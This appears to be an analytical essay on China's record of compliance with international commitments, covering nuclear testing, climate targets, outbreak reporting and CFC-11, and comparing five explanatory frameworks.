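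The new American evidence is mainly seismic. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, and that it was very unlikely to be anything but a single explosion. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

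The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors, first said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time, as Guyana Inquirer's *No evidence to support US claim China conducted nuclear blast test* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. It could not determine their cause with confidence. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations based on such weak signals are rough.

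NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found one small signal from the region. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

A rough calculation shows why the signal settles so little. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use

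m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 then implies about 5 tons of TNT, though the formula comes from much larger tests. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report that puts the effect of decoupling in rock at a factor of 20 to 40. A decoupled nuclear test could therefore have had a true yield of roughly 110 to 220 tons, which would be consistent with the American claim that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tons. But a few tons of ordinary explosives, or a small earthquake, could also produce a signal of that size.

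Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined satellite images of Lop Nur and concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the allegation of a Chinese nuclear test, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026). The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim, though it fitted earlier suspicions among independent experts.

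China calls the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own nuclear testing, which Trump said in October 2025 he intended to do. The Chinese ambassador in Geneva said that China had "always adhered" to its moratorium. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an Associated Press story that tests producing a nuclear yield would severely damage China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power.

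But fear of damage to its reputation gives a government a reason to hide a test as well as a reason not to conduct one. DiNanno said that the Chinese army had concealed the explosions because it knew they violated test-ban commitments. If he is right, concern for reputation led China to hide its tests but did not prevent them. As the compliance condition implies, this fear deters little when detection is unlikely. If DiNanno is wrong, China has kept its moratorium for 30 years although no treaty in force requires it, and concern for its image is one plausible reason.

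Better monitoring could help distinguish between these possibilities. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, American officials proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments in confidential talks with China. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* quotes a source who said Chinese officials had raised the idea of reciprocal visits themselves. If China has nothing to hide at Lop Nur, it could improve its image by accepting sensors. But a country with a much smaller arsenal than its rival also has military reasons for secrecy, so a refusal would not be good evidence of a test.

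### A breach in one field

George Downs and Michael Jones argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, which can differ between treaties. They dispute the assumption, behind the idea that reputation makes states comply, that breaking one promise makes partners doubt the others. In their view, if a state breaks an agreement because keeping it has become unexpectedly burdensome, other governments should doubt its word mainly on agreements that the same kind of pressure could affect and that it values no more than the one it broke.

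On this view, breaking a promise on Hong Kong should damage China's credibility on political autonomy but not on tariffs. Events after the June 2020 security law broadly fit this prediction. In November, China and 14 other Asia-Pacific countries signed a large trade agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership. Japan and Australia both signed, although Chinese officials were reportedly blocking Australian coal at the time. In December, the European Union reached an investment agreement in principle with Beijing. The European Parliament later froze it, but mainly because China had sanctioned some of its members in a dispute over Xinjiang. In Taiwan, by contrast, Hong Kong's experience further discredited the "one country, two systems" formula that Beijing offers the island, even within the more China-friendly opposition.

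A state's reputations in different areas aren't entirely separate. American politicians often cite Hong Kong, the South China Sea and commercial hacking together as proof that China does not keep its word. They may be drawing on a general distrust of Beijing rather than updating their view after each breach. Even so, Downs and Jones's argument is a reason for caution about using China's arms control record to predict whether it will keep its promises on AI.

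Rachel Brewster's *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009) raises a different objection, that the damage from a breach may fall on a government's successors, so leaders who expect to leave office soon have less reason to care about it. This problem should matter less in China, where one party has ruled since 1949 and Xi has faced no presidential term limit since 2018. A similar problem may matter more for companies and local officials. For example, a trader who sells missile parts keeps the profit, while the government bears most of the embarrassment.

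### Which audience counts

A government can also lose standing with one group of countries and keep it with another. At the UN Human Rights Council in June 2020, Cuba spoke for 53 countries that welcomed the Hong Kong security law, while Britain spoke for 27 that criticised it. In October 2022 the council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. Many developing countries backed China both times. Some depend on Chinese loans and trade, and many governments dislike outside criticism of their own record, so their support does not show that they thought China had kept its promises. Their support still reduced the harm that Western criticism did to China.

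China seems to pay most attention to developing countries' opinions when the issue is sovereignty or human rights, where it presents itself as one of them. Western opinion has also mattered on human rights, at least in China's decisions to sign treaties. China signed the two main UN human rights covenants in 1997 and 1998, while it was trying to improve relations with Western governments, but ratified only the one on economic and social rights. On missile exports, it responded mainly to the United States, which could offer technology or impose sanctions. Western and developing countries mostly wanted the same thing on the nuclear test ban, so it is unclear from that case which group mattered more.

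The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a better test, because developing countries supplied most of the 122 votes for it and Western nuclear powers opposed it. China stayed out, as did every other nuclear-armed state. It wants the approval of the non-nuclear majority, but evidently not enough to give up its arsenal.

Chinese nuclear diplomacy still appeals to that majority. At a meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called for nuclear weapons to be completely banned and destroyed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) traces the formula back to Jiang Zemin in 1999 and adds that China still refuses three-way arms talks because the American and Russian arsenals are much larger. According to Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026), the three leaders promised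 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no dates or mechanisms. Calling for abolition requires almost nothing of China while no nuclear power is about to disarm. The limits Washington wants, however, would restrict a Chinese stockpile that, by American estimates, has grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

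## Domestic legitimacy and divided interests at home

Foreign governments can criticise China's leaders or put tariffs on Chinese exports, but only people inside China could realistically end Communist Party rule. Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* that this explains much of how Beijing chooses among international rules. They do not expect it to reject the existing order wholesale. They think Party rule conflicts with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order built on state sovereignty, in which each government keeps its own controls over its markets.

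### Centrality and heterogeneity

The Party faces no competitive elections, so it stays in power partly by force and partly because many people support it. Weiss and Wallace trace that support to nationalism, economic growth and public safety. The Party claims to have ended China's humiliation by foreign powers, it has presided over decades of rising incomes, and it promises to protect people from dangers such as epidemics and pollution. An issue has high centrality when failure on it could weaken one of these sources of support enough to threaten the leaders' hold on power.

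Heterogeneity is how far groups inside the country disagree over an issue. No organised group in China campaigns to give up the claim to Taiwan, but exporters want a weak currency, while importers and many consumers would gain from a stronger one. David Steinberg and Victor Shih, whose work Weiss and Wallace cite, found that lobbying by exporters influenced Chinese exchange-rate policy in the 2000s. This lobbying conflicted with an international commitment, because International Monetary Fund rules forbid members to manipulate exchange rates for an unfair advantage.

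The centrality of an issue mainly affects what China's leaders will agree to. On a central issue, as with core interests, yielding to foreign pressure may hurt them more at home than any penalty other countries can impose. The heterogeneity of domestic interests mainly affects what happens after they have agreed, because the ministries, provinces and companies that must carry out the agreement may have reasons not to. In the 1990s, for example, China signed several intellectual property agreements with the United States. According to the political scientists Andrew Mertha and Robert Pahre, China only partly implemented them, so American negotiators came back to ask for more.

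The table arranges most of the examples that Weiss and Wallace use. The placements are approximate, since some issues have moved over time.

| | Little disagreement at home | Much disagreement at home |
|---|---|---|
| **High centrality** | Rejects promises that weaken the Party and keeps those that help it (territorial sovereignty) | Makes promises that suit the leaders and delivers them unevenly (trade, exchange rates, climate since about 2013) |
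| **Low centrality** | Most open to foreign pressure and praise (much of arms control) | Makes loose promises with weak follow-through (climate before about 2013) |

Humanitarian intervention is harder to classify because it matters little to the Party until it looks like a precedent for removing governments. In 2011 China abstained when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the air campaign that followed helped bring down the government. From that October, China joined Russia in vetoing resolutions on Syria.

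High centrality alone does not predict whether China will keep a promise. It pushed Beijing towards a breach in Hong Kong, where protesters challenged the Party's authority, but towards stricter limits on pollution once smog had become a political problem. Analysts also have to judge whether a commitment would strengthen or weaken the pillar at stake. They have to do so before the outcome is known, or the explanation becomes circular, as it does when core interests are identified afterwards. One useful check is to look at what leaders punish their subordinates for. From 2007, provincial officials could lose awards and promotions if they missed their energy-saving targets, which was evidence that Beijing took those targets seriously before any results were in.

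### Nationalism and room to compromise

Foreign diplomats have reason to be sceptical when Chinese officials say that public opinion ties their hands, because the Party controls the press and the police. In a 2013 article on nationalist protest, Weiss compared two crises with the United States. In 1999, after a NATO strike hit China's embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government let crowds attack American diplomatic buildings. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the government kept protesters off the streets. Weiss argues that allowing protest is a credible sign of resolve, because crowds can turn against the government and are hard to disperse once gathered, and that preventing protest signals that Beijing wants a deal.

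Public anger limits Chinese leaders, but they have some control over its scale. After the South China Sea arbitration award in July 2016, small crowds picketed KFC restaurants and state media told them to stop. Beijing had already rejected the award, so the protesters did not force that decision. Accepting the award might have provoked a much larger reaction, and the leaders presumably knew it.

*Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Fravel, 2005) suggests that domestic weakness can make an international commitment more attractive to leaders. Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949 and found that it had offered substantial compromises in 17, usually settling for less than half of the contested land. He links these offers to periods of insecurity: the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the aftermath of the 1989 Tiananmen protests,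 and separatist violence in Xinjiang. Leaders facing unrest near a border wanted neighbours to close it, refuse shelter to rebels and recognise Chinese rule, and they gave up land in return. China took 6% of the land it disputed with Nepal and 4% of the Pamir mountain territory it disputed with Tajikistan. It compromised in one of four disputes over offshore islands. It offered no compromise over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao, which Fravel calls homeland disputes because national unification is closely tied to the Party's legitimacy. His evidence concerns the making of border agreements, so it is little help in judging how well China kept them.

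### Climate targets and dirty air

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, China resisted outside checks on its domestic targets. Its position softened over the following years as coal burning, which emits both carbon dioxide and the fine particles in smog, became a political problem in its cities. In January 2013, particle levels in Beijing briefly rose to more than 30 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline. Officials could not easily play the problem down because the American embassy had been publishing its own readings since 2008.

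That September, the government ordered the Beijing region to cut fine particles by 25% by 2017, and the city's annual average fell by about a third. In November 2014 Xi announced with Obama that China's emissions would peak around 2030. This sequence fits Weiss and Wallace's argument, since a threat to public safety had made an international promise on emissions easier to make. But the leaders wanted to manage the issue themselves. In 2015 censors removed *Under the Dome*, a documentary on smog by the journalist Chai Jing, after it drew well over 100 million views in about a week.

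Cleaner air also doesn't always mean lower carbon emissions. Power station filters remove particles but not carbon dioxide. A plant that turns coal into gas in a remote province can clean the air of a distant city while raising total emissions.

Shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, China announced its first numerical climate pledge, which was to cut carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP) by 40–45% from its 2005 level by 2020. The state newspaper China Daily, citing a government white paper, reported an actual cut of 48.4%. The pledge was not especially demanding, because by official figures energy use per unit of GDP had fallen 47% in the 15 years before 2005. But that decline had stalled after 2002, so Beijing had to restart it.

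| Target | Status | Promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity, 2020 | International pledge | 40–45% below 2005 | 48.4% |
| Non-fossil share of energy, 2020 | International pledge | About 15% | 16% |
| Carbon intensity, 2025 | Domestic plan | 18% below 2020 | 17.7% on the new measure, 12.4% on the old |
| Non-fossil share of energy, 2025 | Domestic plan | About 20% | 21.7% |

The two targets for 2025 were domestic, but the carbon intensity target was a step towards an international pledge to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% from the 2005 level by 2030. The official result, which People's Daily's *China steps up efforts to combat climate change* (2026) repeated in November, narrowly missed the target. The Grantham Research Institute at LSE, using the old measure, reports a cut of 12.4%, well short of the target.

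Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, explains why the two figures for the same five years differ. The old measure counted all the carbon in coal, oil and gas, including fuel that chemical plants use as raw material. The new one appears to exclude that raw material and add emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making. Both changes improved the new figure, because cement output fell by 30% as construction slumped, while the use of fuel as raw material grew by 13% a year.

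Emissions equal carbon intensity multiplied by GDP, and China's economy grew by roughly 30% over the five years. A 12.4% cut in intensity implies that emissions rose by about 14%, while a 17.7% cut implies a rise of about 7%. The difference is about 730 million tonnes a year, roughly what Germany emits. Myllyvirta could attribute only about half of it to the new scope, and suspects that the rest reflects missing emissions from the chemical industry.

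The new measure also makes the 2030 pledge easier to keep. Combining the 48.4% cut with the old figure for 2020–2025 puts intensity in 2025 about 55% below its 2005 level, so China would need a further cut of 23% by 2030. Its new five-year plan sets a target of 17%. With the new figure, intensity in 2025 is about 57.5% below its 2005 level, and a 17% cut would bring the total to just under 65%. The second calculation is rough because it joins two different measures. In *Q&A*, a guide to the plan, Patel (2026) reports Myllyvirta's estimate that emissions could rise by 3–6% under the new target, whereas the old measure would have required a 2% fall.

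Three energy specialists defend the new measure in Eco-Business' *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, arguing that including industrial processes strengthens the long-term effort to cut emissions. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University thinks the 17% target may prove harder to meet than the old 18% one because the property slump that reduced demand for steel and cement may not continue, according to Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*. The Paris Agreement also lets countries choose how to measure their targets. But China had confirmed the old definition to the UN in 2024, and it switched without publishing the new method when its own figures indicated that it would clearly miss its target. That looks more like reinterpreting a commitment than keeping it.

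China did best where its targets helped industries that leaders wanted to expand. Wind, solar and electric vehicles bring growth, and electric and other new energy vehicles made up just over half of new vehicle sales in 2025. Cutting carbon intensity depends on groups with more to lose. Chemical plants drove more than half of the growth in fossil fuel use between 2020 and 2025, and the new plan treats coal-to-oil and coal-to-gas projects as part of the country's energy security. When power shortages hit about 20 provinces in 2021, Beijing ordered mines to dig more coal. The environment minister, Huang Runqiu, blamed the slow progress on the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions, which probably contributed.

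### Reporting outbreaks

Leaders whose legitimacy depends on keeping the public safe have a reason to raise the alarm quickly about an epidemic, but they may also be reluctant to, because the first reports of an outbreak are evidence that officials have failed to do so.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. In a 2004 study of the politics of the epidemic, Yanzhong Huang explains that Chinese rules treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. In late January, an expert report marked "top secret" reached the provincial health bureau and lay unopened for almost three days because nobody with clearance to read it was available.

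China gave the World Health Organization some figures on SARS in February 2003 but released little more during March, when the national legislature was installing a new government. On 3 April the health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, then told journalists that a single military hospital had 60. On 20 April the government removed the minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

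This secrecy probably broke no clear international rule. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the spread of disease, then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members rewrote the regulations in 2005, largely because of SARS. Governments must now assess any unusual outbreak and notify WHO within 24 hours if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must then keep supplying detailed information, including laboratory results. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them, but there is no penalty for breaking the regulations.

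China also built an online system through which hospitals could report infections directly to Beijing. When China found the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu in March 2013, it told WHO within days of confirming them and shared the virus's genetic sequences.

The new rules and the new system worked much less well in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019, the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent internal notice about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notice leaked. The next day, the commission published a bulletin on 27 cases. WHO's office in China found the bulletin online, WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. Whether China's notification was late depends on when officials knew enough to answer the four questions, and outsiders have only a partial account of that.

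The evidence on the following weeks is stronger. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it through a colleague in Australia. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, and the meeting's papers raised the possibility of spread between people. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and three days later Beijing sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

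Local officials had their own reasons to play down the outbreak. Wuhan reported no new cases for most of the time that the city and provincial legislatures were holding their annual meetings. The mayor later said on state television that he needed authorisation from above to release information. In February Beijing replaced the Party leaders of Wuhan and Hubei province.

These dismissals put the blame on local government, but the 14 January meeting was national, and national health officials had also restricted what laboratories could publish in early January. Both local and national officials were therefore slow to share what they knew. Divided interests explain part of the delay, and the leaders' own fear of bad news probably explains more. H7N9 had been easier to report because it spread poorly between people and posed much less danger to the economy or to officials' careers.

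### The return of CFC-11

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China closed its declared production in 2007 with money from the treaty's fund. The rule was precise, the issue threatened none of the pillars of the Party's rule, and China appeared to be complying fully.

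Scientists discovered otherwise by measuring the air. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average, so natural processes remove roughly one fifty-second of it each year. If C is its concentration and ΔC the yearly change, global emissions E are approximately

E ≈ k(ΔC + C/52)

where k converts the concentration into tonnes, and is somewhat over 20,000 tonnes for each part per trillion. With no emissions, a concentration of 235 parts per trillion would fall by about 4.5 a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it actually fell by about 2.1 a year, because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking. By 2015–2017 it was falling by only about 1. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Leaks from old products should have stayed level or declined, so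 somebody was probably making the gas again.

Montzka's team also found a growing difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres, and readings in Hawaii that pointed to eastern Asia. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jumped when the wind brought polluted air. The researchers used weather models to trace where the air in each sample had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the readings.

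"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations" estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The two monitoring stations used could not detect emissions from much of western and southern China, so the source of the rest remained uncertain.

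In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, often because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected more than 1,000 companies and said it had found the gas at only ten, far too few to explain the atmospheric readings. It also shut down illegal production sites, promised its own monitoring network and began prosecutions.

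In 2021 Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park put emissions from eastern China in 2019 at about 5,000 tonnes, also no higher than before the increase.

Beijing very probably did not decide to break this promise. The state gained almost nothing from cheaper foam, and it had already closed the industry and accepted payment for doing so. But the gas was hard to overlook completely. Much of it stays trapped in the foam, so production must have been far larger than emissions, and the treaty's technical panel estimated production at 40,000–70,000 tonnes a year worldwide. Officials could have found more of the gas if they had looked. The rapid fall after the discovery also shows that the state could stop most production once its leaders made this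 a priority. Under the treaty, China was responsible for the production either way.

The condition for when cheating is worthwhile also applies to a foam maker. Until 2018 its chance of detection, *q*, was close to zero, so even a heavy fine would have deterred it little. Air monitoring raised the chance that other governments would detect a breach by China, but only inspectors on the ground could identify a particular factory.

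### Selective adaptation and local enforcement

Pitman Potter, a Canadian scholar of Chinese law, developed the concept of "selective adaptation", which helps explain failures to carry out international commitments. It describes how officials and lawyers interpret foreign rules through local norms as they put them into practice. Their interpretation depends on how they perceive a rule's purpose, whether the rule can work alongside existing norms, and whether the people affected regard it as legitimate. Unlike "selective compliance", the term describes how a rule changes in practice even when nobody intends to break it.

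Outbreak reporting fits this description well. China accepted the duty to notify WHO, but officials were used to clearing bad news with their superiors before releasing it, and in January 2020 they followed that older habit instead. Selective adaptation explains less about CFC-11, because Chinese officials easily understood a ban on a chemical, and the foam makers could ignore it without reinterpreting it.

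Potter's other idea, institutional capacity, fits the ozone case better. He means an organisation's ability to carry out its tasks, which depends on its purpose, location, working habits and how far its staff pursue its goals instead of their own. Location mattered a great deal in Chinese environmental policy because for years local governments paid and appointed the inspectors who were supposed to police local factories, while depending on those factories for jobs and taxes. Peter Lorentzen, Pierre Landry and John Yasuda, in a 2014 study that Weiss and Wallace cite, found that cities dominated by large industrial firms were slower to publish the pollution information that Beijing required. In 2016 Beijing began moving control of local environmental monitoring and inspection up to the provinces, though the provinces still had their own interest in growth.

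Chayes and Chayes would call the CFC-11 case a failure of capacity, and money and technical help from the treaty's fund did close the original factories. But the later crackdown relied mainly on inspections and prosecutions, and came only after other governments had published evidence. Any pledge that Chinese AI companies had to carry out would also depend on both Beijing's intentions and its control over the companies. Beijing would find it easier to enforce a rule on a few AI firms than on thousands of small foam makers, but a large firm can also have more influence over the officials who regulate it.

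## How the five explanations fare on the same cases

Each explanation looks convincing on the cases its supporters usually choose, so the table applies all five to the same twelve commitments. The predictions are rough judgements based on what an observer could have known beforehand. "Keep" means that, if the explanation is right, Beijing has a reason to carry out the promise. "Break" means that Beijing has a reason to refuse, or that nothing would stop a breach. "Uneven" means that some parts of the state or economy would comply and others would not. An issue counts as core here if it involves territory, Party rule or state security.

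| Commitment | Core interests | Legal form | Power | Reputation | Domestic politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rulings | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Uneven | Mostly kept |
| WTO market reforms | Keep | Break | Break | Unclear | Uneven | Partly kept |
| Joint Declaration on Hong Kong | Break | Keep | Break | Unclear | Break | Overridden |
| South China Sea award | Break | Keep | Break | Unclear | Break | Rejected |
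| 2015 peacekeeping pledge | Keep | Break | Break | Keep | Keep | Kept |
| 2015 hacking pledge | Keep | Break | Keep while threatened | Unclear | Uneven | Hacking fell, then resumed |
| Phase One purchases | Keep | Unclear | Break | Keep | Uneven | Missed widely |
| Nuclear test ban | Break | Unclear | Break | Keep | Keep | Signed; no acknowledged test since |
| Missile export promises | Keep | Break | Keep under sanctions | Keep | Uneven | State stopped more than firms did |
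| 2020 carbon target | Keep | Break | Break | Keep | Uneven | Met |
| CFC-11 ban | Keep | Keep | Break | Keep | Uneven | Firms broke it; state then enforced it |
| Outbreak reporting, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | Break | Unclear | Uneven | Notified, then withheld information |

The power explanation is wrong about the peacekeeping force, the test ban and the carbon target, where China did broadly what it had promised although nobody could have punished it for doing less. The core-interests explanation is wrong mainly about the market reforms, Phase One and CFC-11, where China broke commitments on matters that few people would call vital. Legal form clearly fits only the two WTO rows. Reputation can't easily explain why China missed purchase targets that anyone could check against trade statistics.

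The domestic politics explanation has no serious failures, but it predicts "uneven" in eight rows, and almost any result between full compliance and open refusal fits that word. Counting correct cells would therefore favor the vaguest explanation. A better test is to compare the explanations on cases where they disagree and the outcome is fairly clear.

### Cases that separate the explanations

The Joint Declaration is the best evidence that binding force alone does not make China keep its commitments. Britain and China registered the treaty with the United Nations in 1985, and its clauses were specific enough for Britain to list the ones that Beijing had overridden. China's 2020 carbon target had no comparable legal force and no partner entitled to complain, yet China met it. The comparison does not test delegation, because the Joint Declaration never gave a court the right to judge a breach.

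China's interest in foreign technology and the legal form of its hacking pledge were the same in 2018 as in 2015, so neither can explain why intrusions fell and then resumed. American threats and the Party's control over its hackers did change, but this case cannot show which was responsible.

On the test ban, power and core interests both gave China reasons to stay out. Only concern for its image, and the weak domestic resistance that let leaders act on it, predicted that China would sign. This inference depends on Johnston's evidence that the weapons scientists wanted more tests and that Washington offered nothing. A smaller example supports him. Ann Kent, in an earlier chapter, *China's participation in international organisations*, thinks China was readier to accept core labour standards because it wanted senior positions in the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers'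 rights. Both examples date from before China joined the WTO, when it had more recognition still to win.

Explanations that treat China as a single actor making a single choice fit the CFC-11 case poorly, because the gains went to foam makers, not Beijing. Only an explanation based on divided interests inside China accounts for the breach. It does not explain why the breach ended so fast, since the factories' incentives did not change until the state cracked down on them. Foreign scientists had published the evidence by then, so embarrassment or fear of what other governments might do more likely prompted the crackdown.

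### Where the evidence cannot decide

China's rejection of the South China Sea award is its most famous breach, but it is nearly useless for telling the explanations apart. The case involved territory, nationalist feeling at home, an outside judge and a much weaker opponent, and any one of these would have been reason enough for China to reject the award. Because all four were present, no amount of detail about the case can show how much each contributed.

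Cases where only some of these conditions were present help a little to separate their effects. Most of China's land border disputes also involved territory, but they provoked less nationalist feeling than Taiwan does, and China usually compromised. Territory alone therefore does not lead to refusal. But China negotiated those settlements directly with its neighbours, so they don't show how it would treat a judge's ruling on the same land.

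Taiwan is China's clearest core interest, yet China has compromised even there. It accepted joint membership with Taiwan in the Asian Development Bank, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the WTO, where Taiwan takes part under names that avoid calling it a country. When Kent wrote her chapter, these were the only international organisations in which Beijing had relaxed its refusal of joint membership. She concluded that China insisted less on sovereignty in finance and trade than in human rights, the environment and security. So China can compromise on a core interest if the economic gain is large and it can protect its formal claim.

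China already disliked outside judges when it was weak. In *Law and Power in China's International Relations*, the American law professor Jerome Cohen (2019) recalls a 1972 dinner with Premier Zhou Enlai and his advisers, where he suggested that China nominate a judge to the International Court of Justice. The officials laughed. They assumed that most of the judges would be prejudiced against an Asian communist state. China was poor and isolated then, and the conversation was not about territory. More recently, China suspended its WTO case over market-economy status before the panel could publish a ruling. Some of its resistance to verdicts therefore seems to be independent of both core interests and power, although the gains from WTO membership were large enough for China to accept WTO dispute settlement. Cohen notes that people who hoped this acceptance would spread to disputes over sovereignty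 have so far been disappointed.

A territorial dispute that China had agreed to put before a judge would settle much of this, but there isn't one.

### Foot and Walter's comparison

Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter's *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011) is the most systematic attempt to test rival explanations on the same set of issues. It covers the use of force, the international monitoring of national economic policy, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change and financial regulation. For each issue, Foot and Walter ask how closely China and the United States have followed global norms, which are broader than treaty rules. For example, the International Monetary Fund's rule against currency manipulation is based on a norm that countries with trade surpluses and countries with deficits should share the burden of adjusting. China came to object to the rule partly because it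 thought the rule required too little of the United States.

*Global norms and major state behaviour* (Foot and Walter, 2013) uses three variables: how well a global norm fits the dominant norms at home; whether the government regards the norm as legitimate, both in how states made it and in how it distributes burdens and benefits; and how following it would affect the global hierarchy of power. Which of them matters depends on the norm's domestic salience, meaning how directly it affects the way social and political life is organised inside the country. When salience is high, fit with domestic norms decides whether the government follows the global norm. When salience is low, the government has more freedom, and legitimacy and the effect on power matter more. In *Discussing China and Global Norms With Rosemary Foot* (The Diplomat, 2016), Foot also lists the breadth of international agreement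 behind a norm among the factors that matter when salience is low.

The framework overlaps with the five explanations. Salience is close to Weiss and Wallace's centrality, and the breadth of agreement behind a norm is close to what Johnston thought had influenced China on the test ban. But none of the five has an equivalent of perceived fairness, which helps explain China's behavior on climate change and exchange rates. In both cases China accepted that there should be rules but argued that rich countries should bear more of the cost.

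In Daniel Drezner's summary of the book, China moved from generally low consistency with international norms to gradually higher levels in four of the five areas, all but economic policy. The United States was more selective, although it had promoted many of the norms itself. In financial regulation, for example, disputes among American interests prevented the United States from implementing the Basel II capital standards, which an international committee of bank supervisors agreed in 2004. Foot and Walter judge that China applied the Basel standards to its major banks relatively effectively.

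Drezner's summary appears in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Foot and Walter. In the reply, they list climate change and economic policy as areas where China's consistency was still fairly low. Both statements can be true if China's climate record had improved from a very poor start, but the summary alone gives too favorable an impression.

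Foot and Walter also found that it made little difference how legalised a norm was, meaning how far it imposed obligations and provided for enforcement. Miles Kahler, another reviewer, found this surprising. Foot and Walter answered that enforcement matters only when a norm and a state's interests are badly aligned, and that even then it is unlikely to be decisive for a great power. WTO panel rulings often did change Chinese conduct, but none of the five areas Foot and Walter studied had anything like the WTO's routine of rulings backed by authorised retaliation, so it would be misleading to treat their result as a finding about courts.

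Drezner's main objection is that realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, would predict much the same pattern, since powerful states follow norms that suit them. Foot and Walter largely concede the overlap, which again suggests that the same evidence fits several explanations. Kahler objects that leaving out human rights and democratisation skews the results in China's favour. He is probably right about China's average compliance, but adding human rights would have supported Foot and Walter's explanation, because those norms reach deep into domestic politics and fit Party rule badly.

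Kahler also predicted that as China grew stronger, its consistency would be no greater than America's and probably less. Later assessments tend to support him. Foot has since argued that under Xi, China is more willing to decide for itself what counts as responsible behaviour, although on some issues it only wants a larger voice in existing institutions. Jones and Yeo go further in *China and the Challenge to Global Order* (2022), arguing that China now seeks to subvert long-standing arrangements in several domains, though not all. The rise in consistency that Foot and Walter described may therefore have ended.

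### Kent's levels of compliance

Kent (2007), in *Beyond Compliance*, was more optimistic. She followed China's conduct since the 1970s in bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament and the International Monetary Fund, and concluded that taking part in them gradually socialises difficult states. Bath explains in a review that Kent chose China because, as an authoritarian state, it was a "least-likely" case for compliance and so a hard test of theories about why states obey international law. Kent also distinguished compliance (implementing and enforcing a treaty's requirements) from cooperation (supporting the treaty's purpose instead of trying to block it).

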